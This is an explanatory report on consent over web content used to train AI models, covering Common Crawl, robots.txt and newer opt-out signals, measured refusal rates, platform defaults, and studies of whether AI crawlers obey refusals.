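# Consent and bargaining over web content used to train AI models

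## How web content becomes training data, and who can refuse it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words. Most of those words come from web pages that people wrote for other purposes, such as to report news, review products or answer strangers' questions. AI developers have usually copied these pages without asking. Since 2023, many site owners, publishers and authors have tried to stop the copying or charge for it, and some have sued. Developers have responded by promising to respect refusals, paying for licences and defending the copying as legal.

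The effect of a refusal depends on who makes it and when. Several organisations may copy a page before it is used to train a model, and the author usually deals with none of them.

### From a forum post to a model

Suppose a plumber explains on a small home-repair forum how to free a seized radiator valve. Some weeks later a crawler (a program that automatically fetches web pages in bulk) requests the page. Crawlers normally identify themselves by name, and compliant ones first read the site's robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each named crawler may fetch. The file is only a request, so to block a crawler the forum's owner has to configure the server to reject it. The owner can do both, and can find the crawler's visit in the server's log, but the plumber has no access to the file, the server or the log.

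The crawler may well be CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has archived samples of the web since 2007 and offers them for free. Its November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages. Whether the plumber's answer is included depends largely on links. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's staff and found that they have ranked domains by "harmonic centrality" since 2017. A domain's score is a sum over all other domains, each of which adds one divided by the number of links separating the two. A domain one link away adds 1, and a domain two links away adds a half. CCBot fetches more pages from high-scoring domains, but it takes only a sample from any domain.

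Common Crawl (2024) estimated in a submission to the British government that its archive supplies 70–90% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read) in the training data of nearly all large language models. The organisation was arguing for a copyright exception and showed no calculation, but the documented cases are consistent with its estimate. Baack puts the share above 80% for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 76% for the main stage of training. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also collect pages directly with their own crawlers, in which case a site's owner can find the developer's name in the server log.

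Once the page is in the archive, a change to robots.txt affects only future visits. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), explained that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the address out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. The old copy stays in files that anyone may already have downloaded. By Skrenta's account, a "no captures" result from the index doesn't establish what the files hold, so a publisher can't rely on it to check whether the old copy remains.

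Dataset makers filter the raw archive before developers train on it, because it is full of menus, spam and duplicates. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) compares several of the resulting corpora. Google's C4 has 175 billion tokens, and RefinedWeb, the data behind the Falcon models, has 580 billion. The paper's own corpus, also called Dolma, has 3 trillion, including 89 billion from Reddit.

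*Olmo 3* describes the filtering in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple rules against spam, adult content, repetition, odd lengths and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the original documents, although many of the discarded ones were duplicates of pages that survived. The plumber's answer is more likely than most documents to be kept, because the developers trained the classifier partly on examples of good text from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations.

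All these filters measure usefulness. The only check for permission, if any, happened when CCBot read the site's robots.txt, perhaps years earlier. A dataset maker could check again and drop pages from sites that have since refused, because Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it collects. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) includes them in its file list.

Even that check would miss some text. When several sites carry near-identical documents, the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one. If another site has copied the plumber's answer, the pipeline may keep that site's copy, which the original forum's robots.txt never covered. Participants raised the same weakness at a 2024 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which works on the Internet's long-term design. They pointed out that robots.txt is separate from the content it covers, so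 a preference is lost when text moves to another site unless someone restates it there (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*).

Finally, a developer trains a model on the corpus. Anyone can look for the plumber's answer in an open corpus such as Dolma, but for most commercial models, hardly anyone outside the company can. Soldaini and colleagues found that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their data, in some cases not even its size. A refusal at this point comes too late to affect the model. Nottingham and Krishnan explain that a model uses everything it has learned at once, so its operator can't exclude one author's text from a particular answer. The developer can only omit the text from the next model.

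### Training, search and live requests

A company may fetch a web page to train a model, to build a search index, or to answer a chatbot user's question. OpenAI uses a separately named bot for each purpose. GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot collects them for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User fetches them in response to users' requests. A site owner can use robots.txt to allow the search bot and refuse the training bot. OpenAI warns that these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request.

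The purpose of copying a page also affects the price and the legal claim. Live requests recur with every question, so a site can charge for each visit. A training copy can be fetched once and reused for years. In an American court, a developer who copied pages for training will argue fair use. Live answers raise a further issue because they may repeat a page's wording or make it unnecessary for the user to visit the page.

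A crawler's name indicates only the purpose its operator declares. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both training and search. CCBot has no single purpose, because a linguist, a search start-up and an AI developer can all use the same archived copy.

For years, site owners willingly let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Training AI models on those pages breaks this exchange, because a model's answer normally doesn't link to the pages the model was trained on and may remove the reason to visit them. Many search companies also train models, so an owner who blocks a crawler used for both search and training also loses visitors from search.

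### Who wrote the post, who owns it and who controls it

A contributor is the person who wrote the text, and a rightsholder is the owner of its copyright. The plumber is both. At a newspaper, a reporter usually writes the article and the employer owns the copyright. The newspaper also runs the site, so it can both block a crawler and sue over a copy. A platform is a site whose owner publishes mainly what other people write. The owner can block a crawler, but the power to sue over a copy belongs to the rightsholders. A scraping company may also collect pages on behalf of clients, in which case the site's owner may never learn which developer received them.

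Reddit's user agreement, as quoted by Redact, a seller of software for deleting old posts, gives Reddit a perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive and sublicensable licence that extends to training AI. Because the licence is non-exclusive, users keep the copyright in their posts and may license them to others. But because it is also sublicensable and irrevocable, Reddit can pass its permission on to an AI developer, and users can't prevent this by withdrawing theirs. Reddit can also try to shut out developers that haven't paid, even though it doesn't own the posts.

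Fortune (2025) reported that Reddit had sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a California court over the use of its users' comments, which Reddit had already licensed to Google and OpenAI. Anthropic disputes the claims. Reddit argues that its licences protect users because they let it enforce the deletion of posts. That is a real advantage over scraping, because a company that scrapes posts hasn't agreed to delete them. But the licences don't bring users any money. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major data deals, including Reddit's, and only 7 paid the people who had made the content.

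### Grounds for refusal, and what happens by default

A refusal can rest on copyright, on contract terms or on technical control of access.

Copyright applies further along the route from web page to training data than any other means of refusal. A plumber who explains on a forum how to free a stuck valve has a claim against anyone who copies the words, including a dataset maker or developer that never visited the forum. Copyright covers only the wording, so anyone may learn and repeat the method. A lawsuit over one forum answer would also cost far more than the answer could earn.

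Contract terms bind only those who accept them. A forum's terms of service may forbid scraping, but a dataset maker that downloads the forum's pages from Common Crawl has dealt only with Common Crawl. In 2026 the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* demanded that Common Crawl warn its users against unauthorised uses of publishers' content and tell them that such use breaches the archive's own terms. This would pass publishers' refusals on to those who download the archive.

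Technical control means logins, paywalls and servers that reject crawlers. It works only until the first copy leaves the site, though American law also allows a claim against anyone who bypasses such a barrier. Some barriers are weaker than they look. According to PPC Land, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive holds millions of news articles that are normally paywalled. Skrenta replied that CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, never goes behind paywalls. Both statements can be true if a site sends the full text to every visitor and relies on code in the browser to hide it.

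Each of these grounds requires somebody to act, and usually nobody does. The default is the rule for a page about which no one has expressed a wish. An opt-in rule forbids copying the page until the person entitled to decide agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until that person objects. Copyright law is ordinarily opt-in, subject to its exceptions, and robots.txt is opt-out. Much of the dispute between publishers and Common Crawl is about which default should apply. In a letter quoted by Search Engine Journal, the publishers' association DCN insists that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Common Crawl wants to keep archiving public pages unless robots.txt forbids it, and argues that any opt-out from AI training should bind whoever does the training.

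The choice between opt-in and opt-out rules matters most for people who will never state a preference: authors who have died, owners of abandoned forums, and anyone who wrote before language models existed and hasn't returned to their pages since. An opt-out rule makes all their pages available for training. Refusal is common but far from universal. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% of sites refuse CCBot.

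A right to refuse is worth money only if refusal would leave the other side worse off. Bargaining power here means what each side can do if they reach no agreement. If a developer could replace the home-repair forum's answers with equally useful text for $50,000, it would have no reason to pay the forum more than that, however much the answers improve its model. If an older copy is in a free archive and the courts allow its use, the replacement costs almost nothing and the forum has little to sell. Reddit is in a stronger position because its users write new posts every day and it can block crawlers and pay for lawsuits. The plumber can stop posting, but no developer would notice the loss of one person's answers.

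## Opt-out signals and who sets them

People who post on a forum can't edit its robots.txt file, so a refusal has to come from whoever runs or hosts the site. They can publish an opt-out signal, which is a machine-readable statement that AI developers may not train on the content. There are several competing formats, some of which list the crawlers that should stay away, while others list the uses that the owner refuses.

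### The formats

A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. The format dates from the 1990s and specifies only names and paths, so a site owner who objects to AI training has to know which crawlers collect training data. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi et al., 2026) lists seven such crawlers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Common Crawl, Apple, Meta and ByteDance.

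Site owners can disallow Google-Extended to ask Google to keep their pages out of some of its generative AI. Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the pages, and it still crawls them for search after an owner opts out.

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is a format for refusing text and data mining, the term European copyright law uses. An owner can put the refusal in a file at a fixed address, in an HTTP header (information a server sends with a page) or in a tag in the page's code. Owners can also put a "noai" tag in the page's code or an HTTP header. Some publish a file called ai.txt, sometimes with a statement in ordinary language that a crawler can't reliably interpret.

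Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for many other companies' sites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. A site's owner adds a line to robots.txt to say yes or no to search, training, and "AI input", which means giving a page to a model while it answers a question. The line covers what a crawler's operator does with pages after fetching them, not which pages the crawler may fetch.

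The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, has been trying to agree on a common format. Its working group started in January 2025 with a deadline of August 2025, later moved to August 2026 (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) for November 2025, the group was "back to square one" after its text failed a last call, the final check for agreement. Members then removed many of the disputed terms. Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), has only two categories, training and search, and includes a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. Another version followed in September. In November, the group's chair asked on the mailing list whether to hold a further meeting in February 2027 (IETF, 2026).

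The group is slow partly because every definition favours somebody. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, by digitalmedusa, describes how members widened the training category from "foundation models" to any AI model that can generate content. In the August draft, the training category does not cover spam filters. The search category covers services that direct people to the original page but excludes summaries. Some members wanted another category for live AI answers. They argued, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), that these answers are replacing the search traffic that small publishers depend on. Another member objected that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The August draft has no category for live AI answers.

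*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a way for owners to attach the vocabulary to a page. To refuse AI training, an owner would put "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or in the HTTP header. This means nearly the same as Cloudflare's "Content-Signal: ai-train=no", but a crawler programmed to look for one won't necessarily recognise the other.

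### Reading one file

Suppose the forum's owner publishes this robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

| Crawler | Group it follows | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | Its own | It fetches nothing |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Its own | It fetches nothing, so new posts stay out of the archive |
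| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | Asterisk | It may fetch every page, but Anthropic shouldn't train on them |
| Googlebot | Asterisk | It may fetch every page for search, but Google shouldn't train on them |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI, search) | Asterisk | It may fetch every page for search, but OpenAI shouldn't train on them |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, live requests) | Asterisk | It may fetch every page, and the owner has stated no preference about live answers |

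Much of this depends on the Content-Signal line. A developer whose software handles only the older rules will find "Allow: /" and take everything. The owner also hasn't named Google-Extended, so the pages are open under Google's own control. To be safe, the owner would have to publish the signal, name every training crawler, and update the list whenever a new developer appears.

Under the grouping rule, an owner can also omit a training signal by accident. If the owner later lets GPTBot into one folder, GPTBot will still follow only its own group, which contains no signal about training unless the owner repeats the line there.

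Blocking CCBot also keeps new posts from Common Crawl's other users, because a rule based on a crawler's name can't separate them from AI developers. Like any robots.txt, the file affects only future visits, and Illyes and Thomson keep that limit in their own scheme. The file also covers only one host, so if the forum keeps its guides on a separate subdomain, that subdomain needs its own robots.txt.

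### How many sites opt out

The usual baseline for opt-out rates is now more than two years old. It comes from Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Consent in Crisis* examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources by number of tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three corpora. The team used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, to recover monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

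Restrictions rose steeply after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023. In mid-2023, sites that fully restricted AI crawlers accounted for about 1% of the tokens in C4. By April 2024, they accounted for about 5% of all C4 tokens and more than 28% of those from its largest and most actively maintained sources. Restrictions rose most among news sites. Among the largest sources, the restricted share of news tokens went from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

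Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as "fully restricted" if it blocked any one of the organisations they tracked, so the total includes sites that blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, those that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3%, and those that blocked Meta held 4.1%. Because C4 was built from Common Crawl, the 13.3% is a better estimate of what a new version would have lost.

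Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for 45% of C4's tokens, about nine times the share that robots.txt restricted. Many sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no matching robots.txt, while others had a restrictive robots.txt and no terms. The two conflict partly because their formats differ. A lawyer can write terms that permit academic research and forbid competing products, but robots.txt lists crawlers by name, so the site's administrator can't express that distinction in it. Some administrators of sites whose terms allowed non-commercial use blocked crawlers altogether, which also kept academics out.

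Longpre and colleagues concentrated on the sites that matter most to developers, while *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers ordinary sites. In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived mainly from recent Common Crawl releases, and 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if it had a TDMRep refusal, a noai tag, a Content-Signal line against training, a rule barring a named AI crawler from the whole site, or a text file containing a refusal in ordinary language.

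Only 45,837 sites had opt-out signals. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Rules for named crawlers and Content Signals made up more than 93% of the opt-outs in every country, while TDMRep, which was designed for opting out, always accounted for less than 2%. Even fewer sites, at most 0.092%, explicitly refused data mining or AI training in their terms of service. This is consistent with the 45% that Longpre's team found in C4, because the team weighted sites by how much text they contained and counted terms that forbade crawling of any kind.

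Startups are about as permissive. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt rules of 569 companies backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor. Eighteen (3.2%) blocked a training crawler from at least one of six common pages, and three (0.5%) blocked an AI search crawler. Only 11 of the 98 files that named GPTBot blocked it, so counting files that mention AI crawlers would greatly overstate refusal. Twenty-six sites, which may include some that block crawlers, had a Content-Signal line, but the paper doesn't report its values. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, but they set their rules for classifying blocks before collecting the data.

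| Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest sources in the training corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 26.5% |
| Random domains in the same corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 3.4% |
| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 31.3% |
| All listed German sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 0.70% |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 3.2% |

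The studies use different definitions, but the two that measured both popular and ordinary sites each found a gap between them. Much of this gap reflects what the sites are for. News and periodicals make up half of the 2,000 largest sources that Longpre's team studied, but 5.3% of the random sample. Paywalls appear on 24.6% of the large sites and 1.6% of the random ones. A newspaper sells its text and may lose readers to a chatbot that can summarise the news. A roofing company publishes text to attract customers, so it has little reason to object if a chatbot repeats it.

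Large sites also have staff who can keep up with crawler names. Lawenda found that ranked sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, and the gap persists after adjustment for country and platform. The gap alone doesn't show that small owners would opt out if they had the time, since they may prefer to stay visible to AI systems or may never have considered the matter.

Refusal rates are high among the sites that AI developers would miss most and low among typical sites, so "a quarter of the web refuses AI training" and "hardly anyone refuses" are both misuses of real numbers.

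### Who writes the refusal

Lawenda also identified who had set each signal. Companies that host shops and websites usually generate robots.txt for their customers from recognisable templates. Lawenda compared every opt-out with these templates, then used the companies' help pages and archived files to find out whether the opt-out was on by default or the owner had to switch it on. Identical files that matched no template probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files.

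Defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform. Its settings allow search, refuse training and leave AI answers unset, producing the same Content-Signal line as the forum's file above. Of 25 Shoptet shops that Lawenda checked in Common Crawl's archive, 23 got the line between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

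Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Delegated consent explains most of the difference between countries under the same European directive. In a statistical model, the Czech rate exceeds the German one by 3.24 percentage points, but by only 0.33 points after adjustment for the platforms that sites use. This association doesn't prove that the platforms caused the gap, but the timing of Shoptet's change makes that likely.

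The effect of a default is plain when one compares vendors:

| Vendor | How the refusal is set | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The customer switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
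| Squarespace (website builder) | The customer switches it on | 0.19% |

These companies have different customers, and shopkeepers may object to AI training more than other site owners do, but it's hard to believe they object thirty times as much.

The 78% and 71% are probably too high for the whole Czech and Slovak webs, because Lawenda derived the lists of domains from Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear on those lists. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so about a third of the opt-outs were missing from that list.

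Sites that had deliberately opted out were the most likely to be missing from the list. Shoptet's default doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 Slovak sites that had switched it on were missing. In the registry sample, defaults account for 30% of opt-outs and individual files for 47%. The 47% overstates how many owners wrote their own refusals, since 43% of the individual files in the study looked machine-generated.

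Lawenda's count omits refusals made within the network of a company such as Cloudflare, which can reject crawlers without leaving a trace in robots.txt or on the page. These percentages therefore understate the influence of intermediaries.

### Whose decision a signal expresses

European law treats an opt-out as a decision by the rightsholder. If a Shoptet merchant never opened the settings page, only Shoptet made a decision. The merchant may agree with the refusal, and some owners do find the setting, since about 1% of the shops have changed their line to permit every use. But robots.txt looks the same whether a merchant approved the default or never knew about it. Keller and Thomson accept in their draft that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and that it may represent the operator's wishes, somebody else's or a mixture.

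A site owner who sets an opt-out signal may not own the content it covers. On a forum, the posts belong to thousands of users. Because robots.txt divides a site by path, the owner can't use it to allow crawling of one user's answers and block another's in the same thread, so any setting will overrule some users.

An image and its opt-out signal may be on different servers. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, drawn from Common Crawl. It omits the address of the page where each image appeared. Many of the images are stored by hosting or delivery companies such as Amazon's cloud service, whose terms don't show what the photographer or page owner wanted. Among images from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

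Photographers also mark the work itself. Lee and colleagues estimated that about 122 million English-captioned entries in CommonPool carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. In a random sample of 955 images, 106 had a watermark. Unlike robots.txt, these marks travel with the image and are more likely to come from the person who made it. But a copyright notice doesn't mention AI training, and when the best of four watermark detectors reported a watermark, it was wrong about half the time.

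The image study also shows that blocking crawlers by name can offer little protection. Anyone who wants the pictures in CommonPool must download them from the listed addresses, and the standard software doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler. Of 1.13 million entries whose hosts had a robots.txt file, nearly half came from hosts that completely blocked GPTBot, but fewer than 2% came from hosts that blocked crawlers not named in the file. A developer using the standard software could therefore download almost all of the images without breaking a robots.txt rule that applies to that software.

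Owners who do name crawlers often miss some. Of the sites in the 2024 audit that blocked at least one AI organisation, 91.5% blocked OpenAI but only 52.2% blocked Meta. Longpre and colleagues thought administrators probably didn't know the less famous names or couldn't keep their lists up to date. On 4.5% of sites, administrators had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic said weren't its crawlers, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers in 2026, Lawenda found that between 20% and 42% named only one company's. Most of these gaps are probably oversights, though a few owners may object to only one developer.

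A refusal in robots.txt is good evidence that whoever controls the server, or the platform behind it, objects, but weak evidence of what the author wants. A missing refusal is weaker evidence still, because the owner may not mind, may be unaware, or may have the crawler's name wrong. Keller and Thomson record a missing refusal as "unknown" and leave each developer to decide what to do about it.

### Whether platforms should refuse by default

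The case for a protective default starts with site owners who will never change the setting. At most 2.1% of one vendor's sites use a refusal that the owner must switch on, so a platform that waits for its customers to act leaves nearly all of them open to training, which is itself a choice made on their behalf. A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than mistaken openness. The owner can lift a refusal and let crawlers collect the pages later, but can't get old copies back after discovering too late that the site was open.

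However, a platform may refuse on behalf of people who would rather be included. A merchant who wants chatbots to recommend the shop's goods could lose sales without knowing why. This objection applies more to IdoSell, which disallows AI robots in robots.txt until the merchant changes a setting, than to Shoptet, which by default refuses only training. A few platforms' defaults could also remove much of the Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text available for training.

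Another objection is that mass defaults may weaken the opt-out signal for everybody. Lawenda points to earlier web privacy signals such as Do Not Track, which had an effect only where recipients accepted them as the user's own choice. If developers can say that most Czech refusals are Shoptet's default settings, they have an excuse to discount the deliberate ones too. It is still unsettled whether a default counts as the rightsholder's decision under European law.

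Lawenda sets out three options for platforms: refuse by default and tell customers how to change the setting, ask each customer at sign-up, or do nothing until the customer acts. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Asking produces the clearest evidence of an owner's decision, and platforms should prefer it for new sites. It is much less effective for a shop that opened years ago and whose owner ignores the platform's emails. For those sites, the better default is for the platform to refuse only AI training and tell the owner, because the owner can still reverse the refusal. Platforms should also label these refusals as platform defaults, so that AI developers can't use them to cast doubt on an owner's explicit choice.

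## Whether crawlers obey, and what blocking costs a site

An opt-out signal works only if the company running the crawler acts on it. In tests, most large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but the tools that fetch pages live for chatbot users often did not check it. Site owners can also block crawlers at the server, but they may lose visitors from search engines, and neither method removes copies already made.

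### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024, updated 2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two small websites and logged every visit for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a single rule, and the other disallowed AI crawlers individually. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, run by the Chinese company ByteDance, read the file but still fetched the pages. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to visit. The sites held only basic text and images, so the operators had little reason to ignore robots.txt, but the operators of six of the seven crawlers that obeyed had also publicly promised to do so.

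The team then asked chatbots to open the two sites. In November 2024, ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants read robots.txt and obeyed it. Compliance was much worse among the apps that outside developers offer inside ChatGPT, many of which fetch pages with their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues found 23 such crawlers among the 5,000 most popular apps. Twenty never requested robots.txt, one usually skipped it, one requested it incorrectly because of a bug, and one obeyed it.

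ChatGPT's own fetcher, ChatGPT-User, did not keep obeying robots.txt. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found that it opened forbidden addresses on a server they ran, while OpenAI's documentation still promised that it would follow robots.txt. OpenAI has since replaced that promise with its warning that the rules may not apply.

The most recent test, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), ran from September to November 2026. The researchers asked AI services questions about pages on their own servers. They put an unguessable code in each page and a tag in each address, so they could match every request to the service behind it, even if the fetcher gave a false name. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's Claude-User had read robots.txt within the previous hour. The team saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User and none that they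 could trace to xAI, the developer of Grok. Because their servers allowed every crawler, the test confirmed that Claude-User reads robots.txt but not that it obeys when a site refuses it access.

| Crawler | Operator's stated policy | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Obeys | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues) |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeys | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues) |
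| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Obeys | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues) |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | None found | Read the file and ignored it (Liu and colleagues) |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Formerly obeyed; now "may not apply" | Obeyed on request in 2024 (Liu and colleagues); didn't request the file in 2026 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Obeys | Reads the file (Chen and colleagues) |
| xAI's fetcher | None found | No traceable request for the file (Chen and colleagues) |

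In a 40-day experiment with 130 self-declared bots on one institution's websites, the bots complied with robots.txt less often as its rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

The exemption treats ChatGPT-User as a kind of browser, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says the same of its own user-triggered fetcher. But a browser shows the page to the person who requested it, while an AI service passes the page to a model and may keep a copy. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one account's question using a page fetched for another account. A service that stores pages and serves them to other users is acting at least partly like a search engine, and site owners wrote robots.txt for search engines.

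The exemption matters more each year. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that fetches prompted by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold on its network during 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, a figure publishers often quote. Growth in live fetching may explain much of that rise, because the figure counts requests, not crawlers, and would increase with live fetching even if no company changed its behaviour. TollBit also sells a paywall for bots, so it gains from alarm about them.

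### Copies made before the refusal

Even if the owner of the home-repair forum blocks every training crawler today and all of them obey, the plumber's old answer will still be in Common Crawl's published files and in any dataset already built from them.

In the CommonPool image study, Lee and colleagues checked the robots.txt files for hosts of 1.13 million images. Around 314,000 of those images were on hosts that now bar CCBot completely, although the collection came from Common Crawl. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners barred CCBot after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That is plausible but not certain, because CCBot visited the page where an image appeared, and the image itself may be on another company's server, which could have barred CCBot all along.

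A rule against CCBot doesn't stop people who use CommonPool, because they download the images again with other software. People had downloaded CommonPool more than 2 million times by July 2025, so site owners keep receiving requests for images found by a crawler they now forbid.

Text datasets also include material from sites that explicitly restrict AI training. Cui and colleagues found such material in FineWeb, a popular open dataset built from Common Crawl. They also found 5,880 conflicts between sites' rules for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and their rules for AI companies' own crawlers. If a site blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but allows CCBot, OpenAI can still download the site's pages from Common Crawl's archive.

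In a test of 2,622 sentences from nine kinds of website, commercial models could reproduce 382. For some news sites that bar AI crawlers, such as al.com and pennlive.com, the models produced nearly the original wording. This is evidence that the text reached the training data, but it doesn't show that a crawler broke a rule, because the developer could have used an older archive or another site's copy.

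Chatbots that search the web can also keep using a site's content after the site has refused crawlers. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites with ten changeable details each, such as a fictional person's home town. Each crawler received its own version, so if a chatbot later gave the home town as Los Angeles, the team knew which crawler had supplied the page. When the team questioned 18 chatbots about the sites, the chatbots often repeated details served only to search engines' crawlers, sometimes contrary to what their developers had disclosed about their sources. Once a search engine had indexed a site, neither a robots.txt refusal nor taking the whole site offline did much to keep its content out of chatbots' answers.

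A site may block every AI crawler correctly and still appear in a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot got the text from a search engine that the site's owner wanted to admit. A BuzzStream study described by PPC Land suggests that some systems take titles, addresses and snippets directly from search results, so they may not need the page at all.

These live copies expire. In TollBit's tests, ChatGPT reused a page for 30 minutes, and Claude was still reusing one after 16 days, when testing ended. Chen and colleagues found that it took from about 30 minutes to a day or more for answers to reflect changes to a page. Such delays are a nuisance for an owner who has just withdrawn a page, but a copy in a training dataset can last as long as somebody keeps the dataset.

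### Blocking crawlers at the network

A server can also refuse a crawler by sending it an error message or a puzzle instead of the page. Many site owners leave this to Cloudflare, which sits between the visitor and the site and handles requests for more than a fifth of the web. Since December 2024, it has offered a tool that enforces the requests in a site's robots.txt file by converting them into firewall rules.

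Blocking a crawler depends on recognising it. The simplest clue is the name sent with its requests, but any software can send the name GPTBot or identify itself as Chrome. Blocking services therefore also check the internet address a request comes from, which they can compare with the ranges that some AI companies publish. They also look at how fast and in what order the visitor opens pages, and at how its software sets up an encrypted connection, which can reveal that a supposed browser is another program.

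Network blocking was already common before Cloudflare made it a routine choice for new customers. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 1,433 sites (14%) blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those also named them in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt miss many popular sites that block AI crawlers.

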